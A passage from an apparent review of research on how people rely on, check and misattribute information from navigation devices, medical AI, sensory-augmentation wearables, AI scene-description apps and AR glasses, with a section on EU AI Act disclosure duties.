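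Other studies have found no link with performance either. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, published in 2025, reports that healthy older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. The paper suggests that confidence determines GPS use more than ability does. It also notes that these drivers may have developed their skills before GPS became common, so the results may not apply to people who have had a phone since childhood. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) state their finding in their title, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance*. The purpose of using GPS also seems to matter. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored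 higher on a map task, even though they also reported depending on it more.

It is fairly clear that people learn less about a route when a device makes the decisions, but much less clear that years of this weaken their ability to learn new places. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to navigate without turn-by-turn directions for a year or more, record everyone's actual use from their phones, and test a few hundred of them before and after.

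### Accidents in the news

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied serious accidents involving satellite navigation. No official database of such accidents existed, so they searched English-language news published since 2010 and found detailed reports of 158 separate incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each one.

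| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespassing | 5 |

Twenty-eight percent of the incidents were fatal, and 52 people died in them. Fifty-seven percent of the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15 percent in a representative sample of American police reports. Many of these drivers hit a wall, building or guardrail on a narrow road, or a bridge too low for their vehicle.

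Lin and colleagues could identify a technical cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of them, the device's data about a road were missing or wrong, most often the road's width, its surface or the height of a bridge. For example, a map might include a road but not show that its bridge was too low for a lorry. Ambiguous or oversimplified instructions contributed to 18 incidents, and so did the choice of route, for example when a device offered a dangerous road as the shortest.

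Not all of the deaths involved misplaced trust. Twenty-one of the fatal incidents involved distraction, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The driver had looked away from the road, which would have been just as dangerous if every instruction had been correct.

The reliance on news reports also limits what we can conclude. Newspapers prefer fatal and bizarre accidents, so the true share of fatal incidents is probably lower than the reported share. Nobody knows how many accidents went unreported or how many the devices prevented, so we can't calculate a rate. Drivers who have done something foolish also have a motive to blame the device. Police caught one man driving the wrong way along an Australian highway for more than 10 kilometres, and he blamed his navigation device.

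The method also leaves out the people most relevant to source monitoring, drivers who wrongly believed they had chosen the road themselves. An accident could enter the collection only if somebody had mentioned the navigation device. Such a driver would have told the police that he chose the road, and unless a passenger corrected him, the newspaper would have reported an ordinary crash.

### What the driver could have seen

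A driver who follows a phone's directions past a warning sign has failed to weigh the source, but one who falls through a gap in an unlit road may have had nothing to weigh it against. Lin and colleagues' totals don't distinguish these situations because they classified incidents by what went wrong with the technology, not by what the driver could see. Individual cases can be used to tell them apart, at least roughly.

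In September 2022, Philip Paxson died after driving off a collapsed bridge at night in Hickory, North Carolina. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him there and that a local resident had told the company about the bridge in 2020. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier, and that state troopers had found no barriers or warning signs. In November 2024, three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car went off a bridge that floods had partly destroyed. The BBC reported that police believed Google Maps had directed them there, and that local people knew about the damage and avoided the bridge.

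| Incident | What happened | Evidence available to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual junction | The screen showed "go straight"; the driver ignored a Yield sign and hit a cyclist | The sign |
| Dirt road in Australia | A family took an apparent shortcut and got stuck for four days | An unsealed surface and torrential rain |
| Motorway ramp beside a railway, at night | The driver turned onto the tracks, and a train destroyed the car 10 kilometres later | Little at the turn, but plenty afterwards |
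| Remote road in Nevada | A couple chose the "shortest path" and got stranded; the husband died | The state of the road, but not how dangerous the route would become |
| Collapsed bridge in North Carolina | The driver fell into the creek | Almost none in the dark |
| Broken bridge in Uttar Pradesh | The car fell onto the riverbed | No barriers or signs |

The drivers in the first two cases had evidence and didn't act on it, but a careful driver could have made the same mistake as the drivers in the last two. Paxson might have been safer if he had distrusted the map, but he would have had to distrust it on every dark road, and nearly all of those roads were fine. Barriers would have prevented both accidents, whatever the drivers believed about their phones.

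The railway case is harder to classify. The road and the tracks ran side by side, so turning onto the wrong one at night was an understandable mistake, but driving 10 kilometres along the tracks is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues suspect that the device made this easier. Navigation software corrects small satellite positioning errors by moving the car's position on the screen to the nearest road. The driver therefore probably saw the car travelling along the motorway, where it should have been. If so, the device misrepresented the evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

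Local knowledge also gives drivers evidence to check a route against. Among the incidents where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78 percent involved drivers from outside the area. This is partly because people use navigation more away from home, but drivers who don't know an area also have less reason to doubt a route. The people who avoided the bridge in Uttar Pradesh already knew about it and didn't need a sign.

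In the accounts that Lin and colleagues quote, drivers remember where the directions came from. A woman who drove into a swamp explained, "This was the road it told me to take." She knew the source but trusted it too much, and since she didn't know the area, she had little else to rely on.

### Endoscopists without their AI boxes

A study of colonoscopy provides a different test of long-term effects, because the hospitals introduced the AI on a known date. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. The box appears on the same video the doctor is searching, much as an AR cue appears in the wearer's view.

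*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland began using it at the end of 2021. After the change, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

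| Period | AI in use | Examinations | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients examined later without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

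However, the doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and the study had no comparison centres that never adopted AI. Healthier patients could also have lowered the rate. In a response to the study, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

The results with AI add to the doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet the detection rate with AI was about 3 percentage points lower than the rate without it a few months earlier. Something else, such as the patients or the workload, may have changed and lowered both later rates, in which case AI is to blame for less of the decline. Or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully even when the AI was on, which would make the decline more worrying.

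Even if AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who has grown used to the AI's box might move the camera a little faster and keep doing so without AI. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by having doctors take extra time over some examinations. If their detection rate returned to its old level, they had kept the skill.

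### Losing a skill and losing a source

People can lose a skill, meaning they can no longer do something unaided that they used to do, or lose track of a source, meaning they forget, or never notice, what the device contributed. A taxi driver who has followed GPS for ten years may be unable to navigate without it and readily admit it. An endoscopist who could find nearly every adenoma without AI may still remember being the first to spot one that the AI had already marked. Testing people without the device would reveal the taxi driver's problem but not the endoscopist's.

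The colonoscopy study measured only what the doctors found. They knew whether the AI was on, but nobody asked them whether they had noticed each adenoma before the AI marked it. Researchers could ask this fairly easily. The software could record when each box appeared, and an eye tracker could record when the doctor first looked at that spot. Researchers could then ask the doctor, at the end of the day and again a week later, which adenomas she had noticed before the box appeared. Asking twice would help show whether she had forgotten the source or never noticed it.

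The navigation studies contain one piece of indirect evidence against source confusion. A review by Miola and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between GPS use and self-rated sense of direction. If drivers took credit for routes that their phones had found, heavy users should rate their sense of direction highly, just as people who have searched with Google tend to overestimate what they know. Perhaps hearing every turn announced makes the phone's role too obvious to forget. But people who doubt their sense of direction also choose to use GPS more, which could hide a tendency among users to take some of the credit. Better evidence would come from asking drivers how they knew where to turn on particular journeys and checking their answers against their phones.

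The two losses could also make each other worse, since a driver who wrongly believes he has learned the way has no reason to practise without the phone.

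## Diaries, interviews and field trials with users of wearable aids

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück built feelSpace, a belt with a compass and a ring of small vibrating motors. The motor nearest to north vibrates, so the vibration moves around the waist as the wearer turns. The belt contains no AI, and unlike a phone it doesn't give directions. But people who wore it for weeks described changes in how they experienced space, which makes it the strongest case of a device's output coming to feel like perception.

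### Seven weeks with a compass belt

Peter König made the belt in 2004 and gave it to Udo Wächter for a pilot study. After six weeks, Wächter could point to his home from a town 100 miles away, according to Nautilus. Some people can do that without a belt, so the story is weak evidence that the belt helped him. The first published experiment, *Beyond sensory substitution*, also trained people for six weeks and reported that the signal improved their performance.

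In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues followed nine young adults who wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks, and five who had no belt. Both groups trained outdoors for about an hour and a half a day and paid attention to how they perceived space. Every week they rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with a set of statements.

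The wearers increasingly agreed that they could tell how streets and places lay in relation to one another. Their ratings rose by 0.11 points a week, or about two-thirds of a point over the study, while those of the other group hardly changed. Ratings of how the signal itself felt, including whether it felt like something other than vibration, rose twice as fast. In the sixth week, one wearer said that "space is getting wider and deeper", and another had noticed that they were using the signal without being aware of it. In a separate analysis of the interviews, Kaspar and colleagues found that eight of the nine wearers, and nobody in the other group, reported a new kind of spatial perception.

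Neither group improved significantly at a task in which participants followed a winding path of about 20 metres while remembering numbers, then tried to return to the start. König and colleagues point out that people can manage such a short walk using their sense of balance, so the task may have given the belt little chance to help. Brain scans before and after the seven weeks showed changes, but these didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the belt may not have caused them.

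Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023) used a much larger space in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*. Twenty-seven people trained with the belt for six weeks, then explored a virtual city for two and a half hours while the belt signalled the city's north. Another 26 people explored the city without a belt or any training. The belt group then did better on every task.

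| Task | Belt during the test | Belt group's advantage (difference in medians) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing north | Off | 80° less error |
| Pointing to buildings | On | 10° less error |
| Putting buildings back: direction | On | 8° less error |
| Putting buildings back: distance | On | 22 m less error |
| Finding the way to a building | On | 44 seconds faster |

The first result looks enormous because the researchers had never told the other group where north was, so those people could only guess. It still shows that belt wearers had learned the direction well enough to manage with the belt off. The other differences are smaller and less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the tests treated about 3,000 pointing trials in each group as if each came from a different person. Schmidt and colleagues also didn't assign people to the groups at random, and six weeks of training may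 have made the belt group more motivated.

Blind people also seem to value the belt. In *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* (Brandebusemeyer, Luther and colleagues, 2021), 11 blind people wore it for seven weeks and reported feeling safer and more confident outdoors. Because of the pandemic, only five of them took part in tests of walking and turning. The research team included someone from the company that sells the belt.

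Like Bach-y-Rita's participants with their camera, all of these wearers knew they had a device on. The belt changed how places seemed to them, but nothing suggests that they forgot it or mistook its information for their own.

### When reports and behaviour disagree

Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?*, tested whether such reports correspond to anything in behaviour. Their device, the NaviEar, plays a sound through headphones that changes as the head turns towards or away from north, much as the sound of wind does for a sailor. Ten people trained with it for five days. Looking back, they rated the signal's integration into their normal hearing at 1.7 out of 5 before training and 3.4 after. Half reported after-effects. Some felt they could still hear the sound, and others knew the compass directions for some minutes after taking the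 device off.

The researchers reasoned that people perceive direction automatically, as when they hear where a voice comes from, so a false signal should pull a trained user off course. Participants walked paths made of straight lines and right-angled turns while the NaviEar gave a biased direction, and the bias had no detectable effect. The device helped people walk in a straight line even before training, and training didn't increase the benefit. Participants may have been reading the sound as they would read a compass.

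With only ten people, Witzel and colleagues could have missed a small effect, but they argue that real perception would have produced large effects. For example, users would have detected a distorted signal about 90 percent of the time, but they did only slightly better than chance.

A laboratory experiment found the opposite pattern, a change in perception that didn't depend on anyone describing a new sense. In *Sensory augmentation*, Schumann and O'Regan (2017) put blindfolded people on a motorised chair and played them the sound of a waterfall that seemed to stay in the north. The researchers distorted the sound so that when the chair turned, it moved half as far or twice as far as it should have. After 25 minutes of training, they switched the sound off and asked people to judge how far the chair had turned.

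Before training with the halved signal, every extra 100 degrees of turning added about 115 degrees to people's estimates, and afterwards it added about 74. With the doubled signal, the figure rose from 87 to 114. Part of the change remained at the next session, typically five days later.

A device's error changed how people felt their own bodies turn, and the change persisted after they stopped using the device. The researchers hadn't told them how far the chair was moving during training. Someone who misjudged a turn five days later would have had no reason to suspect the headphones, and would presumably have said only that the turn felt small. This is the clearest example in these studies of a person not noticing the source of a perception. However, it involves a simple sense that the brain regularly recalibrates, and a wrong name displayed by smart glasses may not have the same effect.

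### How blind users check descriptions

Blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings are probably the most experienced users of machine perception. Early research suggested that they were rather trusting. In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues reported that blind people given wrong captions filled in details to make the captions fit the context. For example, someone whose friend posts about an office party might read the caption "a man on a surfboard" and decide that the party had a beach theme. They would know where the caption came from, but would look for a way it could be true.

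Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) found much more suspicion in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. Sixteen blind and low-vision people, all of whom had used Microsoft's Seeing AI app, spent two weeks with a similar app that the researchers had built. They photographed whatever they wanted described, listened to the description, and rated how much they trusted it, giving an average of 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4.

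This caution was reasonable, because when the researchers compared all 316 descriptions with the photos, they judged that 114 didn't match at all, 101 matched partly and 101 mostly matched. Participants put no trust in 101 descriptions and a great deal in 76. They tended to trust the accurate ones more, so they could to some extent tell good descriptions from bad ones without seeing the photos.

Participants often compared the app's description with something they already knew. Many had touched an object before photographing it. Someone who can feel that they are holding a shirt needs the app only for the colour, and will know something is wrong if it describes a towel. Participants also took 38 "tester photos" of things they knew well. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the app mentioned neither the dishes nor the cutlery. Others photographed the same window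 or telephone from several distances to learn where to hold the camera.

Participants trusted the app's descriptions more when they were testing the app or learning to use it, although those descriptions were hardly more accurate than the rest. Perhaps participants trusted these descriptions more because they could confirm them.

Knowing the context also let people get something useful from a poor description. MacLeod's participants did something similar when they made captions fit, but it works better when the extra information comes from touch or memory. A person who feels a round metal lid and hears "a bottle on a table" can work out that it's probably a jar, which they couldn't do from the caption alone.

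People checked less when checking was awkward. One man photographed a hotel bed because he didn't want to find out by touch whether his roommate was asleep in it. A woman who wanted a chapel to herself photographed the inside, heard no mention of people, and concluded that it was empty. She was right, but she relied on the app to mention anyone who was there, and an app that misses dishes in a sink can also miss a person.

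Another man used the app to settle an argument with a blind friend about what was outside their plane window. They both assumed that an AI would be unbiased. It may well have been, but an unbiased description can still be inaccurate. One woman, by contrast, asked a sighted person to confirm what the app had told her about pictures she planned to post publicly.

Newer apps let people ask questions about a picture and get fluent answers. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using such a system, reports that participants' trust varied with the task and the stakes. They wanted short, direct answers when the stakes were low, and they often checked descriptions with other AI tools. This is sensible as long as the tools don't make the same errors, but two pairs of glasses running the same software might.

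Participants checked text less often than descriptions or locations. One participant trusted what the app read from a package because "the app would not invent information". That assumption is riskier with a language model than with older text-reading software, which was more likely to turn a smudged label into obvious nonsense. A language model can fill in missing words with plausible ones, so someone who hears "take two tablets" in a clear voice has no hint that the number was illegible.

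*Say It My Way* also notes earlier reports that new users of these assistants accept answers without checking until they learn the common errors. Checking therefore seems to come with experience, but people can only learn from the errors they notice. A user who has caught the app confusing two similar tins will check the next tin, but may still trust it with medicine labels if they have never noticed it misread one.

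These users remembered that they were dealing with software, tested it and adjusted their trust, which is good evidence that people don't simply absorb whatever a device tells them. When they relied on it too much, they generally knew the source but either had no easy way to check or saw no need to. However, they had all asked for the description by taking a photo, which makes the source hard to miss.

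### Glasses that offer information unasked

When an assistant speaks up by itself, the wearer doesn't have to make a request. *AiGet* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AR glasses that track where the wearer looks, combine this with a profile of their interests, and use a language model to choose something worth telling them. The glasses can pick things the wearer has barely glanced at. The display shows a few keywords and a picture with a box around the object, while a voice gives the details.

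In the paper's example, a woman walks past a spider lily and the glasses give her information about it. Later she tells a friend who owns a cat that the plant is toxic to pets. The friend trusts her and may never learn that the information came from an AI. If the woman has also forgotten the source, neither can allow for the AI's error rate.

Twelve people tried AiGet in laboratory simulations, and 18 used it while walking, shopping or visiting a museum. Six of the 18 kept using it for up to seven days. Cai and colleagues report that it gave people useful and surprising information, made their activities more enjoyable and revived their curiosity about their surroundings. People could get all of these benefits without being able to say a week later which facts had come from the glasses. The system continually selects new facts to present, so a log of its messages would make wearers' memory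 of the source easy to test. Researchers could mix facts from the log with ones from nearby signs and ask wearers where they had learned each.

Four of AiGet's creators later criticised how their field evaluates such systems. In *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure*, Janaka, Cai and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people doing other things while wearing see-through AR displays, and found that most studies test a fixed design in one situation, during a single short session. Such a study can suit an interface that always behaves the same way, but it can miss how an AI assistant changes what it shows as the situation changes, and how users' trust may grow, or collapse after a mistake, over days.

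Their first proposal is to measure the wearer's two tasks together. An earlier system called GlassMessaging let people send messages 40 percent faster while they did something physical, but their accuracy on the physical task fell from 99.1 to 96.6 percent. Janaka and colleagues would plot the best combinations of performance that people can achieve on both tasks, then record how far short of them a user falls as conditions change. If *d* is that shortfall at each of *N* points, then

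average regret = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Scores on both tasks run from 0 to 1. If the nearest achievable combination is 0.9 for walking and 0.7 for messages, and the user manages 0.8 and 0.6, the shortfall is about 0.14. This measure could show when a wearer is overloaded, which is when we would expect them to remember a fact but forget its source. It wasn't designed for studying memory, however.

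They also propose following trust for at least three sessions and planting deliberate errors, such as a badly timed notification, to see how people recover. For an AR display used in surgery, they would count how often someone acts on a wrong or outdated overlay without checking it independently. This false-reliance rate would be much more informative than asking surgeons whether they trust the display. But none of the measures listed for their four test scenarios covers where people think information came from.

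### What users cannot report

Interviews and diaries are the best way to learn that a vibration has stopped feeling like vibration, or that someone would rather trust an app than touch a hotel bed. They are much worse at revealing mistakes. If an app gives a blind woman 100 descriptions, 30 of them wrong, and she notices 20 of the errors, she can record only those 20 in her diary. She will think the app is wrong 20 percent of the time, and 10 of the 80 descriptions she believes will be false. Gonzalez and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the photos and judging the descriptions themselves.

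Keeping a diary can also change what people do. Gonzalez's participants had to rate their trust in each description as soon as they heard it, which probably made them more careful. Because the ratings were immediate, they can't show what participants would have remembered about the source a week later.

König's wearers had more reason than the other participants to expect a change in how they perceived space, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers chose wearers who were highly motivated and good at introspection, and told them to attend to their perception of space. The other participants got similar instructions but had no belt. A better comparison would include people wearing a belt that vibrated without tracking north.

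Nardini, Scheller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation*, recommend combining interviews with perceptual tests and brain measurements. In their early interviews, people learning to judge depth from a new sound often noticed the sound and the sight one after the other. After training, the two could merge into a single experience. But experiments suggest that people can combine new signals with familiar ones and still separate the two when necessary. Someone who says that a device now feels like part of their senses may therefore still be able to ignore it when it's wrong, and only a test with a wrong signal would show whether they can.

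A person who never noticed a source can't report it. If a researcher asks a hearing-aid wearer which words the device changed that day, the wearer can list only those that caused a noticeable problem. The wearer would answer "none" if the device made no mistakes, but also if every mistake sounded natural. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would need recordings of what reached the microphone and what the device played into the ear.

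## Tests of labels, warnings and other remedies

Each of the three failures needs a different remedy. An outline around a virtual object can help someone notice that it's virtual, but it doesn't help someone who knows that an arrow came from their glasses and doesn't know how often the arrow is wrong. Researchers have tested remedies for over-reliance far more than remedies for unnoticed or forgotten sources, and they have run most of these tests on ordinary screens.

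| Failure | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source not noticed | Visible or audible marks | Proposal, with a memory test planned |
| Source forgotten | Records that link an item to its origin | Prototype, with no test of people's memory |
| Source known but not weighed | Explaining the system's limits | Small, inconsistent effect |
| Source known but not weighed | Confidence displays | Better calibration, but not always better decisions |
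| Source known but not weighed | Feedback on errors | Most reported beliefs stayed the same |
| Source known but not weighed | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Less over-reliance |

### Marks on virtual objects

Petiot and colleagues are looking for marks that help people remember which objects were virtual. They looked for ideas in 151 works of fiction, including films and video games. Virtual objects in these works may glow, look translucent, have a bright outline, lose their colour, or appear as wireframes or clouds of points. Some flicker or briefly change shape.

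The researchers have to make the marks equally conspicuous to compare them fairly. Otherwise, a strong glow might work better than a faint outline just because it is easier to notice. They plan to time 20 to 40 people as they look for one marked object among eight unmarked ones. If people find a slightly transparent object as quickly as one with a thin yellow outline, the two marks count as equally conspicuous. Each mark will have a subtle version and an obvious one.

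In the main experiment, 100 to 200 people will watch 24 short videos. Half will show real objects, a quarter objects with a subtle mark and a quarter objects with an obvious one. The participants will take the memory test about ten days later. The "virtual" objects may be real ones with an effect added to the video, so that only the mark differs. Petiot and colleagues don't seem to have published any results yet.

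The researchers intend to compare four to eight kinds of mark, and each person will see only one kind. With eight kinds and 100 people, each obvious mark would get about 75 answers even if everyone came back for the memory test, which could be too few to rank the marks. Because the researchers will show people the mark and explain it beforehand, the experiment can test whether a familiar mark helps memory, but not whether people would notice or understand a new one in the street.

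Sound is harder to mark. A hearing aid changes nearly everything its wearer hears, so a tone marking all processed sound would play almost constantly. Marking only doubtful words might work better, but the device would have to identify them, and the wearer would have to hear the mark without missing the next word.

### Seamless or visible design

Petiot and colleagues accept that people often have good reasons to want realism. Someone who uses AR to put a mountain view outside their window won't want the mountains to glow. Realism can make games and films more absorbing, and some designers prefer it because it is calmer than bright floating graphics.

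Realistic virtual content can change what people believe about the real world. There is also some evidence that smooth interaction increases over-reliance. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which a seamless conversation about AI advice had this effect, but that work used a chat interface rather than a perceptual display.

Visible marks add clutter. Kim and colleagues found that people walking in AR headsets were less aware of uncommon objects around them when there was more virtual content. In their denser setting, virtual content covered most of the walls, so the study is weak evidence of how much a thin outline would reduce awareness. But 50 outlines on one street would distract people from the traffic, and marks that appeared everywhere would no longer be informative.

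Petiot and colleagues would let users switch the marks on and off. This suits the mountain view the wearer chose better than an advertisement someone else put there. Glasses could keep marks on by default for content the wearer didn't ask for. This would preserve much of the realism people want, but the wearer could still forget which objects had marks.

### Why reading a label once may not be enough

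A label that everyone reads may still be useless a week later, because people have to remember the label as well as what it described. Suppose 90 percent of people notice a label and 40 percent of those remember it after a week, so that 36 percent know the source. A brighter label that everyone noticed would raise that to only 40 percent, unless it was also easier to remember. If 80 percent of those who noticed the original label remembered it, 72 percent would know the source.

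A general notice helps even less. If glasses gave a notice each morning that AI supplies some of the names they show, a wearer who remembered it that evening would still have to work out which of 20 names came from the glasses.

### Records that lead back to the source

A written record doesn't depend on anyone's memory. After Zindulka's experiment on forgotten AI ideas, the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) recommended documenting from the outset how people create something, instead of asking them afterwards.

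Zhu and Huang (2026), in *Spatial Memory for AR Glasses*, describe a prototype that keeps such records of what its wearer has seen. A low-resolution camera watches the surroundings, and software converts each view into a list of numbers that it can compare with the views already saved. It calculates *G*, the difference between the current view and the most similar saved one. It also compares four overlapping regions of the view with regions of similar saved views, and *R* is the largest difference it finds for any region. The view is new enough to photograph if

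*G* ≥ *a*, or *R* ≥ *b* and *G* ≥ *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed thresholds. The second condition can catch a small change, such as a mug that appears on a familiar desk. If the view also lasts long enough, the glasses take a detailed colour photograph. An AI model then describes it, and the system stores the description with the photograph and the time.

When the wearer asks where the mug was, the system searches the descriptions first, then checks the photographs if the descriptions lack the necessary detail. In one example, the description mentions someone pouring liquid into a metal mug, but only the photograph shows which side the handle is on. The system can also reply that it has too little evidence, and its design distinguishes where the mug was last seen from where it is now.

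Zhu and Huang tested the software's selection of photographs on a 131-second recording of a walk, and it chose six of 648 views. They didn't test whether the system improved anyone's memory of a source.

The prototype also records the camera's view but not what the glasses displayed to the wearer. For the man who met Ingrid in the corridor, it might find a photograph of her, which would show that she was there but not whether he recognised her before he read her name. He would need a display log and eye-tracking data to settle that, as in the colonoscopy example. A simpler log could at least show him that the glasses had supplied the name, but he would have no reason to consult it if he were sure that he had recognised her himself.

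Records can also be wrong. In Pereira's experiments, many people accepted a false entry in a saved list even after learning that someone had tampered with an earlier one. Keeping the original photograph is therefore better than keeping only an AI's summary, because the wearer can check the summary against the photograph.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory. It contains four duties:

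- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, sound or text must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by biometric data, must inform the people exposed to it.
- People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deep fakes must disclose this. The same applies to text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

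All four duties are now in force. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, as Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines don't discuss every device covered here, so some entries in this table are inferences from their general rules.

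| Output | Likely position under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Name or icon shown by AR glasses | No mark, because short labels and icons fall outside the marking duty |
| AI-generated object in AR | Machine-readable mark, with a possible exemption for live content |
| Realistic AI-generated person in an AR advertisement | Machine-readable mark, plus disclosure that people can see or hear |
| AI-generated output from a car's navigation system | A simpler machine-readable mark may be enough if the output can't leave the car |
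| Speech after noise reduction | No mark if the meaning stays the same |
| Live translation in a copy of the speaker's voice | Probably a machine-readable mark, with the same possible exemption |
| Boxes drawn on medical images | No mark |
| Voice assistant in glasses | Notice by the start of the first interaction |

The exemption for live content applies only if nobody records or passes on the content, marking isn't technically feasible, and people know that AI produced it. A notice at the start of a session can meet the last condition.

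So Article 50 covers some AR content, but not the label in the corridor or virtual objects that a human artist made without AI. A virtual coffee shop made by such an artist could need no mark, although a passer-by could later remember it as real just as easily as an AI-generated one.

Even where the marking duty applies, the wearer may not see or hear the mark, because it is meant for software. The law requires that people be given the information by their first exposure to the content. For these marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content uses a detection tool. This helps people who are already suspicious, but not those who haven't noticed that a machine was involved, because they won't run the tool.

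The duty to disclose deep fakes requires a label that people can perceive without using a tool, but it doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A bar that put a realistic AI-generated fan in the street to recommend its beer would have to disclose this, but a wearer who generated the same fan for fun would not.

For hearing aids, the exemption depends on whether noise reduction changes the meaning of speech. Turning "fifteen" into "fifty" does change the meaning, but the wearer is unlikely to notice the error, or the device to detect it. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment of such alterations but don't specify how regulators should treat occasional mistakes by a normally accurate device.

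The guidelines acknowledge that people stop paying attention to repeated notices. They say one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, with reminders in riskier cases, such as systems used by older people or in sensitive immersive settings. They also say that one purpose of telling people they are dealing with AI is to help them calibrate their trust better. But the notice only has to disclose that the system is artificial, not how often it's wrong.

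### Explaining limits and showing confidence

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining a system's limits beforehand helps people calibrate their trust. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin marks. For each photograph, they saw the AI's estimate of how likely the mark was to be cancer, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the estimate.

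Beforehand, one group of participants saw examples of confident assessments, a second saw unconfident ones, a third saw both, and a fourth saw none. A fifth saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings of trust and accuracy were from the AI's actual performance.

The examples made no reliable difference. Compared with no examples, explaining the limits affected ratings of individual assessments in only three of six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. It had no clear effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The 15 photographs a person happened to see accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how well trust in individual assessments matched performance, and the information given beforehand added only about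 3 percent.

Calibration didn't improve over the 15 photographs either, perhaps because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. They could see when the AI was unsure, but they weren't told when it was wrong. Wearers of AI glasses may often lack this feedback too. Everyone in the experiment saw the reliability score, so we can't tell from the results whether it helped.

Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence displays improved calibration without guaranteeing better joint decisions. Suppose, for example, that a pair of glasses names 80 people in good light with 95 percent accuracy and 20 people in dim light with 60 percent accuracy. A wearer who accepts every name will get 88 right. With an accurate confidence display, she knows which 20 names to doubt, but if her own guesses in dim light are right only half the time, she should still accept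 them all and will still get 88 right. The display improves her decisions only if she has a more accurate way to identify those 20 people, such as asking them their names, which would bring her score to 96.

### Learning from the AI's mistakes

To study the effect of feedback, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people made a total of 7,200 decisions while using AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each decision, participants saw whether the AI had been correct and estimated how likely it was to be correct in future.

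In 67 percent of cases, the estimate didn't change at all. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as a standard formula for learning from evidence recommends:

new belief = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is the person's belief at the start, *S* is the number of observations that belief counts as, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers since then.

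Rounding could explain some of this apparent stubbornness. If someone starts by thinking the AI is right 80 percent of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten observations, the formula implies that one correct answer should raise the figure to about 82 percent and one wrong answer should lower it to about 73. A person who answers in multiples of five would still say 80 after the correct answer, even if they had updated their belief exactly as they should. Biswas and colleagues also note that an unchanged answer doesn't prove an unchanged belief. They found that people were more likely to change their estimates after more surprising results.

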